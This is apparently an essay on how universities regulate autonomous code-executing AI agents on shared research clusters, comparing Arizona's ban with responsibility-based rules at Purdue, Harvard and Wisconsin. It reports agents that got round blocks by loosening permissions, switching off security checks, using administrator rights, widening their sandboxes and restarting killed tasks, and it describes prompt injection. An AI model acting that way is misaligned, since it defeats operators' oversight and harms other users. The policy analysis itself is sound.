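# University laboratory safety rules for running autonomous code-executing agents

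## Agent runs, their risks and the offices that might regulate them

A code-executing agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it run commands, change files, start jobs or use a network. University researchers use them to write and test software, and some now leave them to run whole series of computational experiments on their own. Universities have long had rules for lasers, chemicals, shared computers and campus networks. Rules for agents are newer, and many come from the staff who run the shared computers. It is still unclear whether safety offices, research computing centres and information security offices could set baseline operating rules for agent experiments, and who at a university has the authority to impose them on a professor's laboratory.

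### How an agent works

The model only produces text. An ordinary program around it, often called a harness, passes text to the model and acts on its replies. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the user's instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as running a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. The cycle repeats until a reply contains no tool request. A single instruction can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

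Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an example in its documentation of an agent fixing a program's failing tests. The model first requests a run of the tests, and three fail. It then requests the two relevant files, followed by an edit and a second test run, which succeeds. In the fourth round it writes a closing message and the run ends. The user can cap the number of rounds or the money spent. Without a cap, the agent continues until the model stops requesting tools, which can take a long time if the instruction is open-ended, such as "improve this codebase".

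At a university the cycle often runs on a shared cluster, a group of linked computers that many researchers use at once. Researchers log in through a login node, a shared machine not meant for heavy computing. They submit their heavy computing jobs to a scheduler, software that queues the jobs and enforces their time and resource limits. An agent can do this too. In a conference demonstration, Lentner, of Purdue University's research computing centre, showed an agent that asked which part of the cluster to use, then wrote a job script, submitted it, monitored the queue and analysed the output of an 11-minute simulation.

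The harness and the model usually run in different places. USC CARC's *AI Coding Agents*, a guide from the University of Southern California's computing centre, explains that the command-line programs for Claude Code and Codex run on the cluster under the researcher's own account, while the models run in the providers' clouds. At each step the program sends the model relevant context, including file contents, command output and error messages. Some of the laboratory's material therefore leaves campus even when nothing goes wrong.

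### Three degrees of supervision

With a supervised coding assistant, a person reviews what the model proposes and controls what runs. The University of Arizona's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* permits this on the university's clusters as long as "the researcher retains control over execution and job submission". In an autonomous loop, an agent repeats actions until it reaches a goal or limit, without a person approving each one. An agent run is unattended when nobody competent to stop it is watching.

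Autonomous and unattended mean different things, though people often treat them as the same. A student who sits beside an autonomous loop all afternoon, ready to kill it, is attending it. An agent that pauses for approval while its owner sleeps is unattended but does little except wait, although any job it has already submitted keeps running. The word "competent" also matters, because a labmate who can see the screen but doesn't know how to cancel the job is no safeguard. Arizona's definition of an autonomous workflow depends on whether someone approves individual actions, so watching the afternoon loop would not be enough to make it acceptable on Arizona's clusters.

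Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes a range of patterns. In the first, the user directs every turn. Further along, a second model checks whether the agent has met a stated goal and sends it back to work if not. At the far end, a schedule or an event starts the agent, "with no human in real time". In practice, these degrees of autonomy often differ by only one permission setting. Anthropic advises using the mode that bypasses approval prompts only in a sandbox, such as a container, which limits the files, systems and networks a program can reach. Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026), a widely copied program for overnight experiments, simply tells users to start their agent and "disable all permissions".

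### One night on a shared cluster

The following case is invented, and it serves as the common test for every approach discussed later. A doctoral student wants to improve a training program, the code that governs how a small AI model learns from data. At 18:00 the student starts an agent on the university's shared cluster, goes home, and returns at 09:00. The agent has:

- four GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation;
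- write access to the group storage where the whole laboratory keeps its files;
- access to the web;
- a key to a commercial model, meaning a secret string that identifies the account and lets the provider bill it.

In each 20-minute cycle, the agent edits the code, runs it and scores the result. It completes 45 cycles in a 15-hour night, using 60 GPU-hours if it keeps all four GPUs throughout. The run is both an autonomous loop, because nobody approves the individual steps, and an unattended run, because nobody is watching.

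Real experiments like this one are fairly common. Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI and Tesla, published his program in March 2026. Its agent edits one file, trains a small language model for exactly five minutes, checks one score, and keeps or discards the change. It runs about 100 experiments a night on a single GPU. Kahn (2026) reported in *The Karpathy Loop* that Karpathy's own agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together sped up the training of a larger model by 11%. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, ran the same program overnight and got 37 experiments, close to the invented student's 45. In a similar academic study, *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), agents improved three starting recipes without human intervention during the search.

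The best evidence of what agents do on a university cluster comes from *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (Zheng, Marthen and colleagues, 2026), which analysed Harvard logs from 7 July to 1 August 2026, when 1,611 users submitted about 7.1 million jobs. People running coding agents were 19.5% of observed users but accounted for 55.8% of submitted jobs and 42.7% of GPU-hours. The median loop of submitting a job, inspecting the result, editing something and resubmitting took 16.3 minutes for agents and 30.1 for humans. Activity continued through nights and weekends, and the median agent process was 7.5 days old. A 15-hour run with 20-minute cycles is modest by comparison.

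Comparisons between agents and humans in these data need some care. Agents share their owners' accounts, so the researchers had to infer which activity came from agents by looking at the programs that started it. People who adopt agents may also have been heavier users to begin with. Neither problem much weakens the basic finding that agents already make up a large part of the cluster's work.

### Who bears the harm

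If the agent deletes or overwrites files, the first harm is to the student's own project. Over the Harvard study period, Zheng and colleagues counted about 101 forced deletions per agent user and 18 per human user. Most deletions are routine cleanup. But in 3.5% of the uses of one form of delete command, the variable meant to hold the folder's name was empty, so the command did not target the intended folder. The student's agent can also write to group storage, so the lost files might belong to a labmate.

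The other direct cost is money, since the provider charges for each of the model's replies. A spending cap may not hold exactly. According to Anthropic, its software compares spending with the cap only after a reply arrives, so the total can exceed the cap by the price of that reply plus whatever any subagents (agents started and directed by another agent) spend before they stop. A run can also cause a scientific loss that a safety officer might not think of. Unless the harness keeps a good log, the student may be unable to tell in the morning which of 45 variants produced the best score, or why the agent made the change that mattered.

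When an agent overloads the cluster, other users' work slows down. The four GPUs are a smaller concern because the scheduler allocates them and reclaims them at the time limit, although an agent that stalls at 20:00 while holding them keeps colleagues waiting for 13 hours. The scheduler does much less to protect the login nodes, the shared storage or its own ability to answer queries. LUMI's *AI agent guide*, a draft for users of a European supercomputer, puts each person's share of a busy login node at about one processor core and 10 gigabytes of memory, less than a recent laptop has. One agent compiling a large program there can slow the machine for everyone. LUMI also forbids tools that query the scheduler every few seconds, because such polling has made the scheduler unresponsive. At Harvard, agents sent 1.7 times as many scheduler queries per job as humans did, and up to 14 times as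 many among high-volume users. They also searched whole folder trees about eight times as often per user. On shared storage, each such search can generate many small requests that delay other people's work.

The university itself bears the harm when credentials or data leak. On many login nodes any user can list the commands that others are running, so a key written into a command is visible to other users until the command finishes, and often afterwards in logs. Zheng and colleagues found 127 exposed keys in three weeks, as well as a server that opened the cluster to the public internet with no password. Attackers can also use prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a web page or code repository for an agent to read. In the Harvard data 77.2% of agent users fetched outside material from the login nodes, and far more of them fetched code and software packages than ran web searches.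 An installation guide is therefore more likely to contain such instructions than a search result. The student's agent has access to the web, a valuable key and the laboratory's files, a combination that such an attacker would want.

People outside the university have the least say in these runs. An agent with a command line and web access can send traffic to other people's machines, and a hijacked one could attack them from a university address. An agent may also do this without being hijacked. When something blocked their task, some Harvard agents loosened file permissions, switched off security checks, retried with administrator rights or widened their own sandbox. All of this happened on the university's own cluster, and Zheng and colleagues report no attack on an outside system. Still, there is little reason to expect that an agent that works around obstacles there would reliably stop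 when the obstacle is somebody else's server.

The student and the laboratory get all the benefit of a successful overnight run, but the only harms they bear directly are those to the project. This is the main reason to consider rules set by someone outside the laboratory.

### The offices

The principal investigator is the researcher, usually a professor, who leads a laboratory or project and is responsible for its work. In the overnight case, this is the student's supervisor, who may not know that the agent is running. The department chair manages the laboratory's department, including its teaching, staff and rooms. The dean heads the school or college above the department and controls much of its budget.

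The environmental health and safety office oversees physical, chemical, biological and radiation hazards. Its staff, who know much more about substances and equipment than about software, inspect laboratories and train the people who work in them.

The research computing centre runs the shared clusters and sets their conditions of use. Michigan State University's centre, ICER, calls itself the "steward" of its cluster in *MSU AUP and ICER Guidelines* and issues guidelines on how the campus-wide acceptable use policy applies there. The staff of such a centre are also the most likely to notice an agent misbehaving overnight, though it may go unnoticed.

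The chief information security officer leads the protection of the university's data, accounts and networks. For example, according to the University of Minnesota's *Artificial Intelligence* guidance, its information security office vets agent products from outside vendors and reviews them again when they change, such as with a new model version.

The vice president for research heads the central research office, which supports grants and oversees compliance with research rules. That office may also help pay for the computers. At the University of Arizona, for example, it funds the clusters together with the chief information officer. The president leads the whole university and answers to its governing board. How much power each of these people has over a single agent run is harder to determine than their titles suggest.

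### Five approaches

Universities could regulate the overnight run in at least five ways, most of which already exist as rules for agents or for other risky work:

1. The research computing centre bans autonomous loops from shared computers and stops any it finds, as the University of Arizona does.
2. The centre allows agents and holds each researcher accountable for everything an agent does under that researcher's account, the position of Purdue RCAC's *Acceptable Use & Etiquette*.
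3. The information security office reviews the agent, its data and its connections, and somebody with the authority to do so approves their use before the run starts.
4. The university treats an agent run as hazardous laboratory work, with a written assessment beforehand, conditions on leaving it unattended, and stop-work authority, meaning the power to order an activity halted until its hazards are under control.
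5. The researcher and the facility that hosts the run design containment for that particular experiment, combining limits on what the experiment itself does with limits that the facility imposes from outside.

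## The case for banning unattended agents on shared computers

The University of Arizona has published its ban as a summary page, *Agentic AI*, and a full policy, which contains the definitions and most of the detail on enforcement. The full policy applies to any AI software that acts through a user's university account or computing allocation, so it also covers an agent on a student's laptop that logs in to the cluster and submits jobs there.

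### What Arizona prohibits

The University of Arizona's full policy defines agentic AI as any AI software that can operate a computer system for its user. That includes running commands, changing files, submitting or cancelling jobs, starting or ending processes, using the network, installing software, calling outside services and directing other agents. The definition excludes chatbots that only answer questions, even if they run on the cluster's own GPUs.

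Arizona prohibits all autonomous workflows, which it defines as autonomous loops that run "without individual human approval" until they meet an objective, condition or threshold set by the user. The policy's seven examples include an AI system that edits code, runs it, evaluates the results and repeats. Other examples include systems that resubmit jobs based on earlier results, change their own resource requests, or create and direct subagents.

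The summary page has a table of ten uses, which comes down to this:

| Arizona's rule | Uses of AI |
|---|---|
| Permitted | Conventional machine learning; running language models and chatbots; coding assistants that suggest or edit code while the user supervises |
| Permitted with restrictions | An agent that runs commands after the user has reviewed and approved them |
| Prohibited | An agent that submits or manages jobs on its own; an unattended agent in control of commands, files or other resources; autonomous loops; subagents that an agent starts or runs by itself; heavy agent work on login nodes; unsupervised deletion and other high-impact operations |

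The summary requires explicit approval for any system command an agent runs, while the full policy requires it only for consequential commands, meaning those that affect jobs, processes, data, permissions or system resources. An agent that lists the contents of one folder without asking breaks the rule in the summary, but arguably not the one in the full policy.

Staff may immediately end a workflow and all its jobs if its behaviour is consistent with an autonomous or badly supervised agent, even when the user's intent is unclear. They don't have to show that the workflow did any harm or be certain that an agent was responsible. They contact the user afterwards, when practical. Researchers may lose access to the cluster, temporarily or permanently, for repeated or significant violations.

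### Why instructions in a prompt do not count

Under Arizona's policy, safeguards that exist only in prompts or agent instructions do not meet the requirement for human oversight. A researcher therefore can't satisfy the requirement just by instructing an agent never to delete files or never to submit more than five jobs. The policy gives no separate reason for this rule, but its next sentence says that agents may behave unpredictably and "circumvent intended safeguards".

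The reasoning is sound because an instruction is only part of the text the harness sends to the model. The model will usually follow it, but nothing on the cluster forces it to. A job limit in the scheduler applies regardless of what the model writes. USC CARC warns that coding agents don't automatically follow the rules of a shared system, and it has added a safety layer for agents on its own clusters. The Harvard agents that loosened permissions and widened their own sandboxes show what can happen when agents can change their own limits.

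NCAR, the US centre for atmospheric research, calls an instruction file in the project folder "the most reliable way" to make an assistant follow its practices. This can be consistent with the other centre's view, since the best way to influence a model may still not restrain it well. Even if the agent obeyed every instruction, no person would be overseeing it.

### The argument for a ban

On a shared cluster, one person's mistake can stop everyone's work. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS) runs Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer with more than 5,000 GPUs. *Agentic Ops* (Gilham, Flansburg and colleagues, 2026) describes how one user there accumulated about a billion small files. The file system can hold only a fixed number of files, whatever their size, and it reached that limit. The user had won a large allocation for an innovative simulation and didn't know that the number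 of files mattered. The paper doesn't attribute this to an agent, so the case also shows that people can bring down a cluster without one. But an agent that has never seen the local rules is as uninformed as that user was, and it can create files much faster.

NERSC, a US national computing centre, warns in its guidance on coding agents that an unrestricted agent can do accidental damage much faster than a human can intervene. If nobody is watching, the damage continues until someone on the staff notices. Bristol's staff have seen several processes at once each querying the scheduler ten times a second. At that rate, a single process left alone from 18:00 to 09:00 would send 540,000 queries, compared with 900 at one query a minute, roughly the pace that LUMI's rules allow. Bristol's staff have also seen as many as 477 simultaneous copies of a command that lists running processes.

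Staff then have to work out what happened, and Arizona cites the difficulty of doing so as one reason for its ban. An agent's commands run under its owner's name, so the cluster's logs alone can't show which ones a person typed. Rerunning the agent may not reproduce the fault, because the model may act differently when given the same instruction again. At Bristol, some agents restarted tasks as soon as staff killed them, which made it harder to isolate the cause of a problem.

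A ban is also simple to apply. Isambard-AI has about 3,800 users, more than 100 for each member of the Bristol team, so the staff could not assess every agent individually. Under Arizona's rule, researchers only have to answer whether a person approves each action. Staff who find a loop don't have to debate whether its owner designed it carefully.

The line is less clear to staff, however, because an approved command and an unapproved one look the same in the logs, and an ordinary script can also submit jobs at 03:00. This is presumably why Arizona lets staff act on suspicion, although they will sometimes kill a legitimate script as a result.

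The ban has little effect on most researchers, because Arizona still permits them to train models and use AI to write code. Fred Hutch, a cancer research centre in Seattle, gives a scientific reason for a similar restriction. It wants AI tools to write workflow files, which are scripts that set out every step of an analysis, but not to submit or manage jobs directly. A person can then review the file before it uses shared resources. The laboratory can also publish the file for others to rerun, which would be harder with a series of jobs improvised by an agent.

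### Hard cases for the definition

A parameter search is a standard way to tune a model. A program trains the model with certain settings, reads the score, chooses new settings and submits another job, often hundreds of times. This closely resembles Arizona's example of resubmitting jobs based on earlier results. The search is allowed only if the program running it isn't agentic AI, and a program that works through a fixed list of settings clearly isn't.

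A Bayesian optimiser is harder to classify. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses that model to pick the next settings, so it could be called an AI application that submits jobs. Fred Hutch expressly allows this kind of tuning. Arizona almost certainly doesn't intend to ban it, since its policy encourages conventional machine learning, but the policy doesn't explain what would exempt it. The best reason is probably that an optimiser can only choose values within a range the researcher set, whereas a code-executing agent can write any command. By that reasoning, a language model that only picks the next value for an ordinary script to submit should also be exempt, though Arizona's wording would probably ban it.

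Arizona's policy conflicts with itself when researchers use reinforcement learning to train a model to program. Researchers have the model write code, run the code against tests, and adjust the model to make successful answers more likely. They may repeat this cycle many thousands of times. Arizona permits model training, but it also applies its agent rules to any language model that can execute commands on the cluster, and nobody could approve thousands of executions one at a time.

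In every agent, the harness executes the code, so having the training program run what the model writes does little to set a training run apart. It would be more useful to ask what the generated code can reach. If each program runs for a few seconds without network access and can't touch the scheduler or the group's files, the training run is much like any other job. If the model gets a full command line under the researcher's account, it is an agent, even though it is still in training. Arizona makes no such distinction, so a careful researcher would have to ask before starting.

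Suppose the student puts the overnight agent in a sandbox on one compute node. The agent has its own copy of the code and a fixed time limit, and it can't contact the scheduler or write to group storage, so it can't submit a thousand jobs or delete a labmate's work. Arizona still prohibits it, because the definition depends on whether a person approves the agent's actions, not on what those actions can affect. NERSC, by contrast, accepts that users may run an agent without approval prompts inside a container with no network access and read-only access to the shared project files.

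A practical defence of Arizona's position is that somebody has to check that the sandbox is closed. Purdue RCAC warns that the sandboxes built into common agents are often unavailable on shared login nodes, and that containers on its systems don't protect users either. An agent that relies on a commercial model also needs a connection to the provider, so a sandbox with no network would require a model hosted on the cluster, or a harness that stays outside and passes only the commands in. Either arrangement can work, but staff can't confirm from a list of running jobs that it is in place. Even so, the ban is hardest to justify for agents in a closed sandbox, because most of Arizona's stated reasons concern harm to shared systems and other people's data, and a well-built sandbox prevents most of that harm.

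The original overnight run is an easy case, because its cycle is the first of Arizona's examples and nobody approves the steps. Staff could end it at any point in the night. To comply, the student could stay awake and approve every consequential command. Alternatively, the student could ask the agent for a script that tests 45 variants, read it, and submit it at 18:00. The scheduler would run the whole batch by morning without the agent. But the student would lose the main benefit of the loop, because the agent could no longer use the results of one variant to design the next.

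### The objection from agent research

That loss is an inconvenience for a student who only wants a better training program, but researchers who study self-improving agents are studying the loop itself. Arizona's example of editing, running, evaluating and repeating fairly describes Karpathy's program and the academic work on agents that improve training recipes. Requiring approval at every step would change the experiment, because researchers would then be measuring an agent together with a person who filters out its worse ideas.

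Safety research has the same problem, because a team that wants to know how often unsupervised agents exceed their permissions has to leave some agents unsupervised. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that runs a computing cluster for safety researchers, tells its users how to keep an agent session running after they disconnect and how to run several agents in parallel. Arizona's rules would bar both if the agents acted without approval.

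Arizona's policy contains no exemption for research. The university could answer that a cluster full of other people's work is the wrong place to test agents that might misbehave. This is a good answer if the researchers can run their tests elsewhere. For a group with no GPUs of its own, the shared cluster may be the only option, and the policy does not provide a separate area for such work.

The University of Arizona doesn't seem to have made this argument in public. Its IT news from late August to mid-November 2026 includes no announcement or defence of the policy, and its research computing news for the preceding year doesn't mention it. The policy has no date or version history, so an outsider can't tell whether the centre has revised it.

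The University of Arizona centre's closest equivalent to an exception process is its support team, which the *Policies* page tells users to contact if they are unsure how a rule applies to a particular workflow. The team can presumably interpret the ban, but no published procedure allows it to grant a waiver. A separate process for special projects covers only temporary increases in computing resources.

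The ban would not be hard to amend. According to the University of Arizona's *Committees* page, a group of researchers and IT professionals from several departments designs and updates the cluster's policies, and this group could add an exemption. It could follow the example of the University of Alabama, whose *Prohibited Tools* page links to a waiver request for researchers who need a banned AI product. Researchers who want to run agent loops could submit a similar form with the sandbox design, the time limit and the name of the person who can stop the run.

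### Comparable rules at other centres

Bristol's rules come closest to Arizona's. BriCS's *Using AI agents with Isambard* tells users to keep the agent on their own machine and not to let it execute commands on the supercomputer without review. The guide is stricter than Arizona's policy in one respect, because it asks users to copy the command into their own terminal and run it themselves, whereas Arizona lets an agent run a command once the user has approved it. But the guide doesn't formally define an autonomous workflow or list any penalties. It asks users with unclear cases to contact the support desk before they proceed.

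Bristol's staff are also putting much of their effort into persuasion. They are writing small packages of local instructions for agents to load. They have considered requiring agents to load them, but Gilham and colleagues wonder whether people would get around the requirement.

Fred Hutch has a partial ban with a different purpose, which is to reduce security and compliance risks. It prohibits any tool on its cluster that sends prompts or data to outside servers. This would rule out the student's agent, which depends on a commercial model, unless the centre approved a documented exception. The ban would allow an agent built on a locally hosted model, but the centre also advises against letting AI submit jobs.

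Other sites mostly restrict agents on login nodes or prohibit particular kinds of behaviour. Clemson University bars coding assistants from its login nodes and forbids rapid loops of scheduler commands, but it allows bounded tasks to run without user interaction inside a compute allocation. CHTC, the University of Wisconsin–Madison's centre for high-throughput computing, tells users not to let agents run unattended for long periods on the machine from which they submit jobs. LUMI advises against relying on long unsupervised sessions because staff may end agent processes without notice if a login node becomes unstable. Arizona's ban is broader because it also covers compute nodes, where the scheduler already limits much of what a job can consume.

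Some administrators have chosen technical limits over a ban. In *HPC meets agentic AI tools, any advice / thoughts?*, a mailing-list exchange about computing clusters, Sayed (2026) reports keeping a backup of all critical and clinical data where no agent can reach it. Agents may do anything with the rest, within limits on how many processes they start and how long their cycles last. Sayed gives no results, so it is hard to know how well this works. But it would protect against lost files and runaway processes while still allowing the overnight loop, which Arizona's ban does not allow.

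## The case for allowing agents and holding the researcher responsible

Purdue, Wisconsin and Harvard let researchers run agents on their clusters and hold them responsible for the results. *Acceptable Use & Etiquette*, the rules of Purdue's research computing centre (RCAC), makes account holders accountable for everything an agent does, "exactly as if you had typed it yourself". Wisconsin's CHTC warns users that "The agent did it" is no defence. FASRC, the research computing group of Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, also makes its users responsible for lost or leaked data and any costs.

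The principle that users are responsible for their accounts predates agents. UAF RCS, the research computing group at the University of Alaska Fairbanks, bans account sharing so that each user is solely responsible for all actions from the account. Applying this principle to agents removes one of Arizona's difficulties, because staff can decide who is at fault without knowing whether a person or an agent typed a command.

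### Rules and advice at the three centres

All three centres mix rules with recommendations in their guidance on agents. The table marks the recommendations as advice.

| | Purdue RCAC | Harvard FASRC | Wisconsin CHTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Account holder, for everything the agent does | Account holder, including data loss, leaks and costs | User, for every command the agent runs |
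| Login nodes | No heavy computing | Limit the number of agents | No large computations or rapid polling |
| Scheduler | All nontrivial work, with a time limit | General cluster rules apply | All computational work |
| Credentials | None in prompts or in files the agent reads | No personal accounts or keys; no elevated privileges | User answers for any exposure |
| Destructive actions | Agent must pause for confirmation | User answers for data loss | No large recursive file operations |
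| Sandboxes | Advice: don't rely on a container alone | Advice: use one where possible | Advice: start the agent in one project folder |
| Monitoring | Advice: no unattended job submission | Monitor sessions actively | No long unattended runs |
| Staff powers | May stop a disruptive agent without notice | May automatically restrict disruptive agents | Not stated for agents |

University policies don't always clearly distinguish rules from advice. Purdue puts its rules under the heading of etiquette, but says that any nontrivial computation "SHALL" go through the scheduler. Its warning against unattended job submission is on a separate page, RCAC's *Best Practices & Limitations*. A student who ignores that warning probably breaks no rule but is still responsible for the result. Harvard tells users to monitor their agents, but doesn't say how closely or what happens if they don't.

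Several national and foreign centres have adopted the same principle with different limits. NCAR's *Using Agentic Coding Assistants* holds users fully responsible, but tells them not to use modes that run commands without asking and to contact the help desk before an assistant runs a large experiment. LUMI bans sharing credentials, which includes giving a cluster password or key to an agent on somebody else's system, but an agent on the user's own workstation may use them. In Finland, Aalto Scientific Computing's *AI Agents on HPC* directs users to run coding tools on a dedicated login server. Aalto's staff ask users which agents they run and offer to go through the logs with them if something goes wrong.

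### Turning rules into software defaults

Purdue has tried to build its rules into the tools themselves. *Hello Computer* (Lentner, 2026), an extended abstract for the PEARC conference on research computing, presents Purdue's experience with context files that describe the cluster to an agent, tool servers that let it work there, and documentation for researchers. In the slides for a talk on the project, Lentner gives the working hypothesis that agents are "mostly harmless" if Purdue shapes their context.

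A context file is plain text that an agent reads at the start of a session. Most entries give a fact about the cluster, the correct command, something the agent must not do, and the reason. The file in RCAC's *Using AI Agents on Gautschi*, written for one of Purdue's clusters, includes instructions to set a time limit on every job and to confirm bulk deletions with the user.

The tool server is a small program on the researcher's own computer that gives the agent functions such as submitting a job, checking a storage quota and searching more than 400 pages of documentation. It connects to the cluster through the researcher's existing login. *ASCEND* (2026), which describes another team's similar system, notes that the Purdue design needs no hosted service. This makes the server easy to adopt, but using the researcher's login also gives the agent all of the researcher's privileges. Because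 one function runs shell commands, the server mostly guides the agent and does little to confine it.

Lentner's slides show a successful demonstration but don't measure how many mistakes the design prevents. Harvard data from Zheng and colleagues offer some indirect support. After a job ran out of memory, agents resubmitted it with the same memory request only 3% of the time, compared with 40% for humans. But 57% of the agent users who had failures saw at least one recur in the same way on a separate occasion. Agents seem to apply a lesson within a session but lose it when the session ends, a problem that a context file could solve.

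Purdue also used to publish permission settings for five agent programs, or harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex, and described the settings as enforced on its clusters. According to RCAC's *Harness Settings (Retired)*, the centre withdrew the settings after review and testing. Users install and configure their own harnesses, and a system-wide settings file doesn't reliably control those copies. The context files also depend on users. RCAC's *Context Files (/etc/agents.d)*, an older page, describes a setup that linked the files to each harness automatically. Now, according to RCAC's *Shared Context*, a harness reads them only after the user connects it, once on each cluster. Purdue's rule that an agent must pause before deleting files therefore depends on each researcher choosing the right settings.

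USC CARC still enforces settings in the agent programs it supports. Its permission files disable the mode that bypasses approval, and only administrators can change them. A separate check examines each shell command or file action, then allows it, blocks it or prompts the user, and logs the result. It blocks a destructive command aimed at another group's project folder even if the file permissions would allow it. Staff tested the check on hundreds of invented commands without executing them, then ran the agents through more than sixty real scenarios during a maintenance window. They adjusted the rules afterwards but don't report how many scenarios went wrong.

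USC acknowledges that a user can still install a separate copy of an agent program, and says that a firm boundary would also need network and credential controls. The University of Vermont (UVM) similarly says that its default Claude Code settings on university-managed computers can't guarantee that the agent won't reach sensitive files. Settings like these help prevent accidents, but they offer much less protection against a student who bypasses the prompts to save time.

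Defaults may also make people less careful. Ross, a member of Wisconsin's CHTC staff, argues in his talk *YOL-No* (2026) that users take the absence of a refusal as permission. His example is a user who assumes that a job must be fine because it didn't hit a quota. This is a problem for an approach that relies on the researcher's judgement. Ross would still keep guardrails, and he recommends combining hard limits, instruction files, approved tools, user education and controlled places to run agents.

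### The argument for responsibility

Existing conduct rules cover most of what an agent can do wrong. Overloading a login node, exposing a key and deleting a colleague's files were misconduct or negligence before anyone had an agent. Lentner argues that agents increase the pace of errors but not their magnitude, and that centres should strengthen the protections they have before inventing new ones. A centre that takes this view doesn't have to define an agent. Bayesian optimisers and reinforcement learning runs, which make Arizona's definition hard to apply, need no special treatment because the user is responsible for them as for any other program.

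Researchers also know which of their files are disposable, which are the only copy, and what score is too good to be true, while a central reviewer would have to ask. Purdue's advice builds on this by separating research from operations. Under it, an agent may iterate freely on analysis code, where mistakes usually do little harm and show up quickly, but the researcher should review every command that moves data, cancels jobs or changes permissions.

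This argument is weaker for the cluster itself. A student can be an expert on training small models but know as little about shared storage as the Isambard-AI user with a billion files did. Purdue warns users that they are least able to catch an agent's errors in subjects they know least about. The context files help only students who connect them.

The best practical argument for allowing agents is that researchers can run useful experiments without submitting a form or waiting for a committee. RCAC calls its stance "proactive engagement, not prohibition". Zheng and colleagues add that a ban would be hard to enforce, because agents use the same commands, files and scheduler as people. A ban also gives researchers who break it a reason to hide problems from staff, while those at a centre that allows agents, such as Aalto, can ask for help.

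### The overnight run under these rules

Suppose the student runs the experiment on Purdue's Gautschi cluster. The harness may run on a login node as long as it uses few resources, but the training must go through the scheduler. Gautschi's main GPU nodes accept jobs of up to two weeks, and its smaller ones up to 24 hours. A 15-hour run is within both limits, so neither would stop it.

The time limit the student sets for each job determines how much GPU time a stall can waste. If the student books all four GPUs for a single 15-hour job and the agent stalls at 20:00, the job wastes 52 GPU-hours by morning. If each 20-minute cycle is a separate job with a 30-minute limit, a stalled experiment wastes at most two GPU-hours. The agent would then have to submit about 45 jobs while the student sleeps, which Purdue advises against because a retry loop can use up an allocation in hours. A sensible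 compromise is to have an ordinary script submit each job with a fixed time limit and stop after 45, so the agent only edits the code. Each job might have to wait in the queue, though, so the student would probably get fewer cycles.

A job's time limit also doesn't stop an agent that runs outside the job, so an agent on a login node can outlive every job it submits. Clemson RCD's *AI Code Assistants on Palmetto* requires users to start agents inside a scheduled job on a compute node, so the scheduler ends the agent when that job reaches its limit. Other centres could copy this simple rule, which works even if the student forgets about the run.

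The account balance is another limit. Once it runs out, the student can't start more charged jobs, which protects other research groups but not labmates who draw on the same balance. The balance doesn't limit spending through the commercial model key.

Files are the weakest point. Lentner's slides list two limits on mass deletion. One is root-squash, which prevents somebody with administrator rights on one machine from using them on shared storage. It does not protect files that the student already has permission to delete, including those in the laboratory's group storage. The other is a confirmation prompt. If the prompt appears at 03:00, when nobody is awake to answer it, the agent waits until 09:00 unless the student has switched the prompts off, which breaks Purdue's rule. Ordinary file permissions should still protect other laboratories' files.

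The student would have more trouble at the other two universities. Harvard prohibits personal keys, so the student would need a university-provided one, and it requires active monitoring, which the student can't do while asleep. Wisconsin wants agents to prepare and troubleshoot jobs, not to run the scientific work themselves, and its rule on unattended runs would prevent the student from leaving the harness on a submission machine overnight. None of the three centres clearly endorses the plan. Purdue comes closest, and a careful version of the run could comply with its rules.

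### Damage to people outside the university

Suppose that at 02:00 the agent reads a planted instruction on a web page and starts attacking a company's server. The scheduler limits GPUs, memory and time regardless of where the agent sends its traffic, so the job could stay within every limit all night.

NERSC addresses this most directly, holding users responsible for an agent's external network activity and forbidding agents to perform security testing. Its general rules for users allow "administrative or legal sanctions". Universities usually rely on control of the account. Virginia Tech's *Acceptable Use Policy*, for example, lets staff kill jobs without warning, suspend or permanently revoke access, and notify the user's faculty sponsor or principal investigator.

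These penalties can prevent a second incident, but they don't repair the company's server or pay for the damage. The student can explain what happened, if the harness kept a log, and can lose access to the cluster, but few doctoral students could pay for a serious loss. Under these rules the student answers to the computing centre, and the centres' guidance on agents doesn't specify who would compensate an outsider.

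### Whether responsibility comes too late

The main objection is that blaming a student after an overnight run does little to prevent harm during it. The threat of a suspended account only works if the student foresees the problem, and it has no direct effect on the agent. The student may also think the risk is worth taking, since others would bear much of the harm.

The Harvard study gives this objection some weight. Zheng and colleagues saw agents run computations directly on login nodes and put production work in a section of the cluster reserved for tests. Some also repeatedly updated the timestamps on temporary files to stop the automatic cleanup from removing them. FASRC's guidance is undated, so these observations can't show whether its rules for agents reduced such behaviour. But Zheng and colleagues, two of whom work at FASRC, conclude that treating agents as ordinary users is not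 a satisfactory response. They propose that clusters recognise agents as separate parties with their own policies. Lentner raises a similar possibility, asking whether an agent might one day have a different identity and different access from its owner.

Defenders of the approach can reply that quotas and scheduler limits apply before any harm is done, whether or not the user is careful. This is largely right for overloaded machines. *Arbiter* (Gardner, Migacz and Haymore, 2019) describes software from the University of Utah's computing centre that slows down anyone who uses too much processor time or memory on a login node. It slows repeat offenders more severely and for longer, and notifies the user and the staff. Such a tool works at any hour, whether or not an agent is responsible for the load.

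Shared file systems limit how much data each group can store, but they have little control over how fast a user looks up files. Zheng and colleagues explain that a fixed limit on lookups would be hard to set, because a limit low enough to stop an agent's search of a large folder tree might also slow a legitimate parallel job. Ross likes hard limits because users can't opt out of them, but he calls them a "blunt instrument" and says agents find ways around them.

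The reply is much less convincing for the other harms. An agent needs very little computing power to leak a key, delete a labmate's only copy of a dataset or attack an outside server. A centre could reduce these risks by giving the agent a key with a low spending limit, write access to a single project folder and a short list of permitted network addresses. The centre could still hold the researcher responsible, but somebody would have to set up these limits before the agent starts running.

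## The case for approval by the information security office

The information security office could set such limits before a run starts, because it already manages many of the accounts, devices and connections that an agent would use. Most of its rules for agents depend on how sensitive the data are, because the office mainly protects data, whereas a computing centre mainly protects a shared machine.

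### How the office regulates

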